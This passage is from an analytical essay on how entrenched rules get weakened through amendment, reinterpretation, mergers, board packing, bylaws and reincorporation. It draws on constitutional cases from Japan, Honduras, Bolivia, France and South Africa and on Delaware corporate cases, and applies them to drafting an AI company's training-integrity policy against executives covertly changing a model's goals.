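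The more effectively an unamendable clause prevents change, the more harm its mistakes do. If the sample policy permanently required approval from "two named people", the company could never replace that procedure with a better one. Germany's drafters reduced this problem by protecting principles and leaving the details open to amendment. A company could likewise make only one sentence unamendable, such as "nobody may secretly change a model's goals", and allow changes to the three clauses by a larger vote or with a guardian's consent. The interpreter would then have more discretion, since people can disagree about what counts as a secret change.

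### Whether a Delaware charter can forbid amendment

Section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law expressly allows a charter to require larger votes than the law otherwise would, but nothing in the law expressly allows a charter to forbid amendment. Whether a charter may do so is therefore uncertain.

The argument for upholding an unamendable clause is that a Delaware charter may include almost any limit on the powers of the company, its directors or its stockholders that is not contrary to state law. Investors who buy shares in a company with an unamendable safety clause have notice of it, and a court might hold them to it.

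The argument against the validity of unamendable clauses starts from section 242, which lets a company amend its charter in any respect, provided that the new text could lawfully appear in an original charter. A flat prohibition takes away that power, so a court could well find it contrary to state law. This argument seems stronger, because the legislature specified that charters may make amendment harder by requiring a larger vote.

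Putting the clause in the original charter probably wouldn't change the answer. Roznai's distinction between a constitution's makers and its later amenders has no obvious equivalent in a company, because both the founders and later stockholders get their powers from the Delaware legislature. The legislature also keeps the right to change the corporation law for existing companies, so it can override any charter clause.

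A company could try to make a rule almost unamendable by requiring every outstanding vote to approve a change. At a listed company, a single stockholder who didn't vote would then prevent any change. Section 102(b)(4) sets no express maximum, but in *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990), Delaware's Supreme Court held that supermajority requirements must be clear and unambiguous because they let a minority block the majority. A unanimity requirement would invite close scrutiny, and would also let any executive with one share veto an improvement to the policy.

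### Binding future boards

Directors who can't rely on a charter clause might prefer to bind their successors by resolution. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected such an attempt in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998).

Mentor Graphics had made a hostile bid for Quickturn and planned to replace its directors. Quickturn had a poison pill to deter such bids, and its board could cancel the pill. To discourage Mentor, the directors added a term that barred any newly elected board, for its first six months, from cancelling the pill if doing so would help a buyer who had backed its election. Stockholders could still have elected a new board, but during that time it could not have made one of its most important decisions.

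Although the restriction would have lasted only six months, the Court held the term invalid under section 141(a) because a limit on a future board's basic authority to direct the company had to be in the charter.

Under the ruling, directors cannot make the sample policy permanent by resolving that no later board may change it. They could ask stockholders to put the limit in the charter. They could also use the charter or bylaws to require a larger board vote to change the policy, so a later board could still change it if enough directors agreed.

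### Contracting away the board's discretion

A contract can also restrict future directors, but only within limits. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that Ken Moelis's consent rights at the investment bank he founded were invalid under section 141(a), the same provision on which *Quickturn* was decided. Shobe and Shobe explain in *Contractual Control in Dual-Class Corporations* that the court objected to veto rights that effectively prevented the board from running the company. The court upheld some of Moelis's rights over the board's composition and rejected others.

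Shobe and Shobe examined dual-class companies that went public between 2000 and 2021 and found that more than a quarter gave insiders significant contractual rights as well as high-vote shares. The ruling therefore threatened arrangements at many companies. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*, the reaction was so fierce that the legislature promptly passed a new section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024.

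Section 122(18) lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, or to act only with the consent of people named in the contract. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the contract's terms must be ones that a charter could lawfully contain, and they must not violate other mandatory rules of Delaware law. The section applies to older contracts too, but not to lawsuits already pending when it took effect, so it did not decide the *Moelis* appeal.

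The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026, without deciding whether the founder's rights had been valid. It held that the stockholder had sued too late, nine years after the company signed the agreement. Gibson Dunn reports that the stockholder had three years to sue from when the provisions were adopted, and that the Court refused to treat them as a continuing wrong that would restart this period. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the Court also avoided ruling on the substance of the section 122 amendment.

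The time limit applied only because the Court classified the provisions as "voidable" rather than "void". A void act has no legal effect, and a stockholder can challenge it at any time. A voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time, and the company can ratify it. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that the test is whether the company could have lawfully reached the same result another way. If it could, the provision is voidable. The Delaware Supreme Court later restated this holding in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, a dispute over similar consent rights.

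Under this test, a consent right is safer than an outright ban on amendment. A company can lawfully require an outside stockholder's vote before it changes a charter clause, so a contract with a similar effect would probably be voidable at worst, and would become harder to challenge after three years. If Delaware law offers no lawful way to forbid amendment altogether, an unamendable clause would be void, and executives could ask a court to disregard it decades later.

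Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the decision will make challenges to stockholder agreements harder in practice. If challengers wait too long, their delay would protect a trust's right to refuse changes to a training policy, but also an old contract that gives a founder control over the board. Anyone who objects to a founder's contractual veto therefore has to sue soon after the company adopts it.

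If an AI company used section 122(18) to give a trust a consent right over the sample policy, the contract would bind later boards, which Quickturn's term could not do. The company and the trust could still agree to change the contract, and a term forbidding them to do so would add little. Judge Benjamin Cardozo described this problem, which Portugal's drafters would later face, in a 1919 New York contract case: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

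## Checking who interprets the rule: change by reinterpretation

A high amendment threshold does not stop people from reinterpreting a rule, and it gives them a reason to try, because anyone who can't win the votes for an amendment will look for a reading that suits them.

Suppose that amending a rule would take executives 10 units of effort, spent winning votes and making concessions, and that getting its interpreter to read it differently would take 4. They will choose the new reading. If the company doubles the effort needed for amendment to 20, or forbids amendment altogether, reinterpretation still takes 4 and the rule is no safer than before. Once amendment is harder than reinterpretation, only a more independent interpreter makes the rule harder to change. For those who want the change, the advantage of an amendment is that it lasts longer, since the next interpreter can reject a new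 reading, as later judges did in Bolivia.

### Japan's Article 9

In the first paragraph of Article 9 of its constitution, Japan renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. In the second, it promises never to maintain armed forces or other "war potential". Amending the constitution requires two thirds of each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then a majority in a referendum. Japan has never amended it.

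Earlier governments had read Article 9 as allowing a defensive force, which could fight only if someone attacked Japan itself. On 1 July 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet extended this to some attacks on other countries. Its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) reasoned in three steps:

1. Article 9 appears to prohibit all use of force. But the constitution also protects the people's right to life and liberty, so it must allow the minimum force needed to defend them. The cabinet took this "basic logic" from a government document of 1972.
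2. Governments had concluded from this logic that only an attack on Japan could justify force.
3. Weapons and the balance of power had since changed, so an attack on a close partner could also threaten Japan's survival. Japan may therefore use minimum force in that case too, if no other means would work.

The 1972 document had used the same logic to conclude that Japan could not fight in defence of another country (collective self-defence). The cabinet kept the premises but changed the conclusion. It also acknowledged that it wanted a new interpretation because the old one might not allow a sufficient response to new threats, which is a reason for wanting a different rule but not evidence of what the existing rule means.

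Abe played down the legal question. According to a transcript in "The World and Japan" Database (2014), he told reporters that this was not an abstract discussion of whether the constitution permits collective self-defence. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research notes that the decision's title does not mention the term "collective self-defence".

The government did submit the change to the Diet, Japan's parliament, as ordinary legislation. The Diet passed it in September 2015 after more than 200 hours of discussion, according to *Japan's Security Policy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). But an ordinary law needs only a simple majority, and there was no referendum.

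Japan's leaders may now have the votes to amend Article 9 openly. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) reports that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party won two thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a joint proposal agreed before February 2027. *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (Report, 2026) explains that her party would keep most of the current wording and add a provision recognising the Self-Defense Forces, while its coalition partner would delete the second paragraph.

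Voters are less keen on an amendment. In a 2026 newspaper poll that Sakaiya cites, 43% preferred to keep relying on interpretation, 38% wanted an amendment, and 12% wanted the government to follow the article strictly. Decades of flexible interpretation have probably reduced the demand for an amendment, because the government can already do most of what it wants. They have also made the text a poor guide to Japan's actual military, since someone who read only Article 9 would not guess that the country has fifth-generation fighter jets and missiles with a range of up to 1,000 kilometres.

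### Honduras and the unamendable ban on re-election

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term. Article 374 made the limit unamendable, and Article 239 removed from office anyone who proposed to change it and barred them from public posts for ten years. In 2009 soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica after he tried to hold a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Congress then cited Article 239 to justify removing him.

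Six years later, judges set the same article aside. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, describes how the ruling National Party first changed who would interpret it. In 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber after they struck down a law on police dismissals. Landau, who had advised the country's truth commission on the 2009 crisis, considers the removals illegal because Congress could not impeach judges at the time. Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress during the removals and had become president of Honduras by the time the new judges heard the case.

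Fifteen members of Congress and a former president, Rafael Callejas, asked the chamber to lift the ban, and it did so unanimously on 22 April 2015. *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (Marsteintredet, 2015) sets out the chamber's two main arguments. One was that the ban and the penalties for opposing it violated human rights protected by the constitution and treaties, including free speech and the right to stand for office. The other was that the ban had once been reasonable but was no longer necessary, because Honduran democracy had become stable.

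According to I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, the judges held that Article 374, the unamendable clause, no longer applied because the rule it protected had already lost its legal effect. This reverses the usual order of a two-step amendment, in which politicians remove the protection before they change the rule. Protecting Article 374 itself from amendment would not have helped, because the judges never claimed to amend anything.

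The court had a fair point about free speech, and Landau accepts that the penalty for proposing a change was badly drafted. But the judges could have removed the penalty and kept the term limit. Landau points out that courts elsewhere have struck down amendments that threatened a constitution's basic principles, whereas this court struck down part of the original constitution. He is unconvinced by the claim that the ban was obsolete, because Congress had relied on it to remove a president only six years earlier.

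Hernández won a second term in 2017. Mendoza (2026) notes in *La herencia de JOH* that the ruling was still in force in July 2026 and that any politician could use it. The ban is still written in the constitution, whereas El Salvador's legislature amended the text of its constitution to allow re-election.

### Bolivia's term limits

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allows a president to be re-elected "once, consecutively", and a transitional provision counted terms that began before the new constitution. Evo Morales had been president since 2006. But in 2013 the constitutional tribunal approved a law that did not count his first term, so he could run again in 2014.

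Morales first tried to amend the constitution so that he could run a fourth time. El Cronista's *Evo para rato* describes the proposal, which would have raised the limit from two consecutive terms to three. In February 2016, 51.3% of voters rejected it. Morales had said beforehand that he would not persist if he lost, according to ALnavío's *Y Evo Morales terminó enganchándose al poder eterno*.

In September 2017 members of his party petitioned the tribunal instead. Bolivians elect its judges, but from lists drawn up by the legislature, which his party controlled. The petition relied on Article 23 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state regulate the right to stand for office "exclusively" on listed grounds, such as age, nationality, residence or a criminal conviction. The list does not include term limits. Bolivia's constitution gives precedence to human rights treaties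 that offer more favourable rights, so the petitioners argued that Article 23 overrode the constitution's term limit.

The tribunal agreed in November 2017. Its judgment, *Sentencia Constitucional Plurinacional 0084/2017*, records that the tribunal had invited the acting president of the legislature to respond because the legislature had passed the electoral law under challenge. He also argued against the limits, and a rule is much easier to reinterpret when the official who would normally defend it opposes it.

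Morales ran in 2019 and resigned that November, amid protests over the disputed result. In June 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, rejected the argument that had let him run. Its notice of the opinion, *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021), explains that Colombia had asked whether the Convention protects unlimited re-election as a human right. MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021) reports the Court's answer that the Convention does not, and that states may prohibit unlimited re-election. Santiago (2021) agrees with the Court's account of the rights involved but thinks the Court exceeded its advisory role on one point.

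Bolivia's tribunal, now with different judges, followed the Court's opinion in December 2023. In May 2025 the full tribunal went further in *Sentencia Constitucional Plurinacional 0007/2025* (2025), which limits presidents to ten years in total, whether or not their terms are consecutive. This reading is also debatable, because "once, consecutively" could mean that a former president may return after a break. The stricter reading kept Morales out of the 2025 election, which benefited his rivals.

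The reversal was also incomplete. The tribunal had removed the term limits from the electoral law in 2017, and in 2025 it held that only the legislature could restore them. In the meantime, an election was held under the wrong interpretation. An AI company might release several generations of models in eight years, and correcting its interpretation of its training-integrity policy would not retrain them.

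### How Delaware reads special share rights

A protection can turn out narrower than its wording suggests even if no one has captured the body that interprets it. Under section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law, holders of a class of shares get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights", even if their shares normally carry no vote.

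In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Neither company asked holders of its non-voting Class A shares to approve the change. Some of these shareholders sued, arguing that the power to sue officers was one of the "powers" of their shares. The trial judge thought this argument had considerable merit based on the word's plain meaning, but ruled against them because of two earlier decisions.

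The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024), holding that the class vote protects only the particular rights that the charter or the statute gives to a class. Every stockholder can sue over an officer's carelessness, so the ability to do so is not a special right of Class A. In one of the earlier decisions, from 1942, a company wanted to issue more of a class of stock that ranked ahead of its common shares. Holders of most of the common shares voted against the plan, but the common stockholders had no separate vote because the plan worsened their position without changing the terms of their shares.

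Both decisions matter for a trust that holds a special share in an AI company. If the trust relies on its general right to sue as a stockholder, the company may be able to limit that right without the trust's consent. If it relies on holding 10% of the votes, the company may be able to dilute its influence by issuing more shares of another class. A veto over changes to the training-integrity policy is safer if the charter states it as a special right of the trust's class, because removing it by amendment would then require the trust's separate vote.

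### Honest adaptation and how to test for it

Some reinterpretation is unavoidable. The drafters of a 1946 constitution could not have considered cyberattacks, and a training policy written in 2026 will have to cover techniques nobody has invented yet. When amendment is practically impossible, a sensible new reading may be the only way to keep an old rule working. Judges can also use interpretation to protect a rule, as Germany's constitutional court did when it read surveillance amendments narrowly in light of Article 79(3).

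Cerqueira (2020) objects in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?* that some changes should be made only through the amendment procedure, whatever their merits, and that courts were misusing human rights treaties to bypass it. Such changes are hard to identify. An assessor can ask who gains from the new reading, whether the interpreter is independent of those who gain, and whether the interpreter has published reasons. The table applies the first two questions.

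| New reading | Who gained | Who interpreted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2014 | The cabinet, which could use force in more situations | The same cabinet |
| Honduras, 2015 | The sitting president and former presidents | A chamber whose judges the ruling party had mostly replaced |
| Bolivia, 2017 | The sitting president | Judges elected from lists that his party controlled |
| Bolivia, 2023–2025 | The former president's rivals | Later judges, following an international court |
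| Fox and Snap, 2024 | Company officers | Judges whom the companies did not choose |

The interpreter's independence best distinguishes these cases. Fox's and Snap's officers gained from the ruling, but the judges owed them nothing and followed a 1942 precedent that the stockholders had not asked them to overrule. All five interpreters gave public reasons, so publication distinguishes the cases least, but it still helps because it lets others check the argument. The Inter-American Court could reject the Bolivian tribunal's reading of Article 23 because the tribunal had committed to it in writing.

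Failing these tests doesn't prove bad faith. Japan's cabinet interpreted its own powers, yet the threats it described were real and many voters accept the outcome. But a new reading that frees the interpreter from a restraint should need someone else's approval. The warning sign was even clearer in Bolivia, where voters had rejected a smaller change less than two years earlier.

### Reading "change to training goals" down to nothing

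Clause 1 of the sample policy requires two approvals before anyone changes "a model's training goals, or the rewards and data that serve them". An executive who wanted to avoid those approvals could narrow the idea of a "change to training goals" one word at a time:

1. "Training" means the first long run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning only adapts a finished model, so it doesn't count.
2. "Goals" means the aims in the company's written specification. Rewards and data count only if they "serve" those aims, so data that serve a secret aim fall outside the clause.
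3. "Change" means replacing one goal with another. Adding a goal or giving an existing one more weight is an adjustment.
4. A new model has no goals until somebody sets them, so its first goals are not a change.

Clause 1 would then apply only when someone replaced a written goal partway through a model's first training run, which nobody would need to do to give a model a secret loyalty.

None of these readings sounds absurd to a busy engineer. Staff may correct training data many times a day, and requiring two signatures for every corrected file would slow the work without making it safer. The third reading could start as a reasonable exception for these corrections and expand to cover new rewards.

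The tests can distinguish the two uses. If the executive who wants a new reward decides that it is an "adjustment" in a memo that only his own lawyers see, the reading fails all three tests. Now suppose engineers ask the guardian to exempt the removal of duplicate files. The guardian agrees in writing, explains why the exemption cannot add a new aim, and sends the decision to the auditor. The engineers gain a little time, but they did not make the decision, and the auditor can check how they use the exemption.

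A drafter can make the first kind of reading harder with a definition and a rule for doubtful cases:

> A "change to training goals" includes setting a new model's first goals. It also includes adding, removing or adjusting any goal, reward or data, for any purpose and at any stage of training, including fine-tuning. If it is unclear whether something counts as such a change, it needs approval. Only the guardian may make an exception, which must be in writing, give reasons, and reach the auditor before anyone relies on it.

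The guardian should also hear the case for the stricter reading before making an exception. In Bolivia the legislature's representative sided with the petitioners, so a company should have someone who does not want the exception, such as the auditor, argue for the stricter reading.

This clause makes the policy depend more on the guardian, and executives who cannot persuade the guardian may try to replace it. Honduras's ruling party needed to remove only four judges to get around a clause that no majority could amend. If executives can replace the guardian through a simple board vote, requiring 80% of stockholders to amend the policy adds little protection. Appointing or removing the guardian should therefore be at least as hard as amending the policy, and executives should have no vote on either.

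## Closing the side routes: workarounds that leave the text intact

Even an independent guardian that can reject self-serving readings of a rule cannot block an action the rule doesn't cover. Executives who fail to amend the sample training-integrity policy may therefore try to get the same result through another power. They might merge the company into a new one with a different charter, appoint friendly directors, or hand the training to a business the guardian doesn't oversee.

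### Mergers that remove protected rights

Delaware's corporation law covers charter amendments and mergers in separate sections with different voting rules, and a merger can often do what an amendment cannot. As the Court of Chancery recounted in its 2024 opinion in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk*, Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1936 that a company could not amend its charter to cancel dividends that had built up on its preferred stock. Four years later, the same court let another company cancel such dividends through a merger. Under the principle lawyers call independent legal significance, an action that satisfies one section of the law is valid even if it produces a result that another section would not allow.

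In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), Chancellor William Allen applied the principle to Time's takeover of Warner. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to acquire the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. Chris-Craft and its subsidiary held a series of Warner preferred stock. Warner's charter required the consent of two thirds of that series to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that harmed its holders. The merger would exchange their shares for a new series of Time stock, and Warner accepted for the sake of argument that the exchange would harm them.

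Allen nevertheless held that Chris-Craft had no separate vote, for three reasons:

1. Section 242, on amendments, gives a class of stock a vote when an amendment harms its rights. Section 251, on mergers, contains no such class vote.
2. The exchange of shares caused the harm, and it took place under section 251. Warner would also have to amend its charter, but only to tidy up after the merger.
3. Another clause in the charter gave these holders a vote on certain mergers, so the drafters knew how to provide one when they wanted to.

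Nine years later the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result because the charter in that case contained a few more words. Avatex created a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. The business would be the same, but Avatex's preferred stockholders would become common stockholders under a charter without their old protections. They alleged that Avatex was so weak financially that their shares held all of its value, yet the merger would give them only about 73% of the new common stock.

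Avatex's charter required two thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Chief Justice Norman Veasey (1998) held that these words gave the holders a vote on a merger that would leave the charter without legal effect, which the court treated as a repeal. The court rejected Avatex's argument that the words covered only a merger that Avatex survived with an amended charter. Every original company disappears in a consolidation, so that reading would have left the word "consolidation" with no purpose.

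Veasey then set out what different wordings achieve, as guidance for future drafters.

| What the charter covers | When the protected holders get a separate vote |
|---|---|
| Amendment, alteration or repeal | When the company amends its charter, but not in a merger |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Also when a merger removes their protections and harms them |
| Any merger | In every merger, including harmless ones |

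Vaguer wording may fail. In a 1992 case, a charter restricted changes "by amendment" to it "or otherwise", and the Court of Chancery held that this did not cover a merger. In 1999 UPS reorganised so that its stockholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company with a different charter. The old charter required a supermajority for "any amendments to or deletion of" one article. The court held that this requirement did not apply, partly because the old charter was technically unchanged.

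Delaware judges defend these results by arguing that companies need predictable rules and that drafters know which words to use. This is a reasonable answer to investors whose lawyers negotiated the charter, but employees and members of the public who rely on a published safety policy are unlikely to know that a merger could remove it. If an AI company's charter required 80% of the votes to "amend or repeal" the sample policy but did not mention mergers, a simple majority could probably approve a merger into a subsidiary whose charter omitted the policy. Section 242(b)(4), which stops a simple majority from deleting a supermajority clause, would not help because it also covers only amendments.

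### A second amendment procedure

Constitutions can also seem to offer more than one route to the same change. Under Article 89 of France's 1958 constitution, both houses of parliament must approve an amendment in identical terms. It then goes to a referendum or, if the president chooses, to a joint session, where it needs three fifths of the votes. Article 11 lets the president call a referendum on a bill about the organisation of public authorities without first winning a vote in either house.

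In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, but he expected parliament to refuse. He put the amendment to a referendum under Article 11, arguing that an election rule concerned the organisation of public authorities. Most constitutional lawyers thought this was unlawful because the constitution had a specific procedure for amendments. The National Assembly brought down his government in protest, and he dissolved the Assembly.

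About 62% of those who voted approved the amendment in October. The president of the Senate asked the Constitutional Council to strike it down, but the Council held that it had no power to review a law the people had adopted by referendum. French voters have elected their presidents directly ever since.

De Gaulle still needed the public's consent. When he used Article 11 again in 1969, for a reform that would have weakened the Senate, voters rejected it and he resigned. A side route in a company may have no comparable check. Suppose a charter required a guardian's consent to amend the sample policy, and another clause let the board "adopt any measure needed to respond to a security emergency". Directors could use the second clause to suspend the two approvals without claiming to amend the policy. The drafter should state that the amendment procedure is the only way to change or suspend the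 policy, and that it prevails over any general power elsewhere in the charter.

### Changing who votes

A two-thirds requirement offers little protection if the people it restrains can choose the voters. South Africa's original constitution, the South Africa Act of 1909, protected the right of some Coloured men in the Cape Province to vote on the same roll as white people. "Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent. Parliament could remove this right only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together, which the governing National Party did not have. It took the party five years to get around the requirement:

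1. In 1951 the two houses, sitting separately, passed a law by simple majorities that moved Coloured voters to a separate roll. The country's highest court struck it down in 1952.
2. Parliament then declared itself a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges. The judges struck that law down too.
3. In 1955 Parliament raised to eleven the number of judges who heard such cases. It also enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how they were chosen, which gave the National Party 77 seats.
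4. In 1956 the enlarged Parliament passed the change with the required two thirds. The enlarged court upheld it later that year by ten votes to one.

The constitution had entrenched the right to vote but not the composition of the Senate. The government could therefore change the Senate's composition by simple majority to get the two-thirds majority it needed, without altering the threshold.

A company can do the same by adding directors. Suppose *s* of a board's *n* members support a change that needs a fraction *q* of the board. The supporters must add at least (*qn* − *s*)/(1 − *q*) new directors who agree with them. If five of nine directors want to weaken the sample policy and the charter requires seven ninths of the board, they must add nine, which would give them 14 votes out of 18. But if the charter requires "seven directors" without fixing the size of the board, they need to add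 only two. A drafter should therefore state the threshold as a fraction, cap the size of the board, and make the cap as hard to change as the policy.

New shares can change a stockholder vote in the same way, and directors have tried to use them against a controller. In 2018 the Redstone family's company, National Amusements, held about 80% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS with about a tenth of the shares. CBS's directors opposed the family's wish to merge CBS with Viacom, which the family also controlled. The directors planned to give voting shares as a dividend to all stockholders, including those whose shares carried no votes. This would have cut National Amusements' voting power to about 17%.

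National Amusements responded by using the votes it still had to amend CBS's bylaws, so that such a dividend needed the approval of 90% of the directors. The Court of Chancery had declined to stop National Amusements from acting during the dispute. The board then approved the dividend by 11 votes to three, or 79%, subject to the court's permission. The two sides settled before trial in September 2018, and the directors abandoned the dividend. The court therefore never decided whether the directors could dilute their controller this way.

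Delaware courts examine some of these tactics closely. Since 1988 they have required a "compelling justification" from directors whose actions affect a vote on electing directors or on control of the company (Reder, Schwartz and Murphy, 2011, *Court bars preferred stock class vote*). A vote on a training policy may fall into neither category, so the company should not rely on a judge to protect that vote. A separate class vote for the guardian is safer, if the charter also stops the company from issuing more shares of the guardian's class to anyone else.

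### Changing a lower-ranking document

Bylaws often contain details that decide how a charter provision works. Air Products tried to exploit this in its hostile bid for Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases. Airgas had a staggered board, and each director served until the annual meeting in the third year after their election. Its charter required 67% of the votes to change the staggered-board provisions.

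At the meeting in September 2010, Air Products won three board seats. It also proposed a bylaw to hold the next annual meeting four months later, in January 2011, when it could try to win more. The bylaw didn't mention directors' terms, but it would have ended one group's terms about eight months early. The proposal won a small majority of the votes cast, well below 67% of all votes.

The Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw because a January meeting would still be an annual meeting in the right calendar year. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in November. It held that the charter gave directors terms of about three years, and that the bylaw effectively amended the charter and removed directors without the vote the charter required.

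The case is encouraging for drafters because the court considered the bylaw's effect as well as its wording. But the decision relied on a long-standing understanding of how staggered boards work, and a training-integrity policy has no such history. If the charter gave an auditor "access to the log" and a new bylaw limited access to one day a year, a judge would have less guidance. The charter should require any bylaw, resolution or contract that reduces the policy's effect to receive the same approval as an amendment.

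### Powers left outside the rule

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows the risk of giving a guardian authority over a mission while leaving someone else to run the business. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement Unilever accepted when it bought the company in 2000. Independent directors who chose their own successors held nine of the 11 board seats, and Unilever filled the other two.

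The agreements divided power between the directors and Unilever:

| Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|
| Primary responsibility for the company's historical social mission | Primary responsibility for finance and operations |
| Power to stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand's integrity | Power to appoint the chief executive, who in turn directed the staff |
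| Oversight of charitable giving | All powers that the agreements did not give to the board |

For two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. The directors sometimes appeared to win. By their account, Unilever in 2008 dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after they objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission.

In July 2021 the directors decided that Ben & Jerry's should not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made its ice cream in Israel and sold it there and in the West Bank. The licence was due to expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive added to the public announcement that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had wanted to leave this out, but he controlled the staff who ran the website.

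Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register an Arabic one. He had been a licensee who depended on Ben & Jerry's to renew his license, and he now owned the local business permanently.

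The directors sued Unilever in July, after the sale had closed. The two sides settled that December, and Zinger kept his rights. The directors had a plausible claim, because the merger agreement required Unilever to let them fulfill their obligations. But their specific power over the trademark only let them stop the chief executive, and the parent company had made this transfer. They also had no veto that would pause the sale until a court could decide.

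It is less clear whether Unilever's action was an abuse. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the historical mission, which had focused on matters such as sustainability and charitable giving, and that the company's articles described the mission as nonpartisan. On that view, the directors had exceeded their powers and Unilever used its own to stop them. Fried and Reiter conclude more generally that guardians who can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

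The independent directors later lost their seats through a lower-ranking document. When Unilever separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025, the new parent amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, which left only the parent's two appointees on the board.

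Under Ben & Jerry's articles, which rank above its bylaws, only a majority of the independent directors can request an independent director's removal. A retroactive term limit has much the same effect as removal without being called that, as Air Products' bylaw would have had at Airgas. Mittal and her former colleagues asked a court in early 2026 for permission to challenge the changes. The Delaware ruling in *Airgas* supports their argument but would not bind a court applying the law of Vermont, where Ben & Jerry's is incorporated.

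An AI company could create the same division of power without noticing. Suppose a guardian must approve changes to the sample policy while executives control the staff, the computers and the trained models. The executives could get around the policy without changing clauses 1 to 3. They could license a model to an affiliate that never adopted the policy and let the affiliate train it further, or they could underfund the auditor.

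A charter can address the first problem by requiring anyone who receives a model for training to first accept the same policy and give the guardian the right to enforce it. The guardian should be notified before such a transfer and be able to pause it, because a lawsuit after the affiliate has a copy may come too late. For the second problem, the charter can set a minimum budget for the auditor and the guardian and let them hire their own staff and lawyers.

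### Moving to another state

A company can also replace its charter by reincorporating in another state. In 2024 the board of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company whose chief executive held about 49% of the votes, proposed to convert it from a Delaware to a Nevada corporation. Its charter required 66⅔% of the votes to "amend or repeal" certain articles, or to adopt anything inconsistent with them. The Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of those articles, so a stockholder sued to enforce the 66⅔% requirement.

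The Court of Chancery ruled for the company. It held that the clause covered only amendments under section 242, and that the conversion took place under section 266, which required a simple majority of the outstanding votes. The stockholder had conceded that the company could have used a merger to avoid the larger vote. The charter also required separate class votes for some mergers and similar transactions, which suggested that its drafters could have included them in the disputed clause.

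If holders cast three quarters of the votes that the chief executive did not control, the conversion needed less than 3% of those cast votes, while an amendment needed about 46%.

Until 2022 widely held companies could hardly ever use this route, because the holders of every outstanding share, including non-voting shares, had to consent to a conversion. Delaware's legislature then reduced the requirement to a simple majority. It also added section 266(k), under which existing restrictions on mergers generally apply to conversions. But the section covers only charter clauses at companies incorporated before 1 August 2022, and agreements with stockholders already in effect by then. A company incorporated later has to mention conversions expressly if its restrictions are to cover them.

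Even when a company obtains the required vote, a Delaware court can review whether the directors and any controlling stockholder acted fairly. The travel website TripAdvisor and its parent company decided to move their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025) notes that the move would have failed without the controlling stockholder's votes.

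Stockholders argued that the move would make it harder for them to sue the people in charge. According to *Delaware Departures* (2025), the Court of Chancery accepted in 2024 that this could give the controller a benefit other stockholders would not share. It therefore applied the "entire fairness" standard, under which a court examines both the process and the terms of a decision, and the defendants generally have to justify them.

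The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 4 February 2025. It applied the business judgment rule, which normally leaves a decision to the directors. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies the Business Judgment Rule to Fiduciary Duty Claims*, the court considered any protection from future lawsuits too speculative to count as a special benefit. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) stresses that the stockholders had alleged no existing or threatened litigation that the move would affect.

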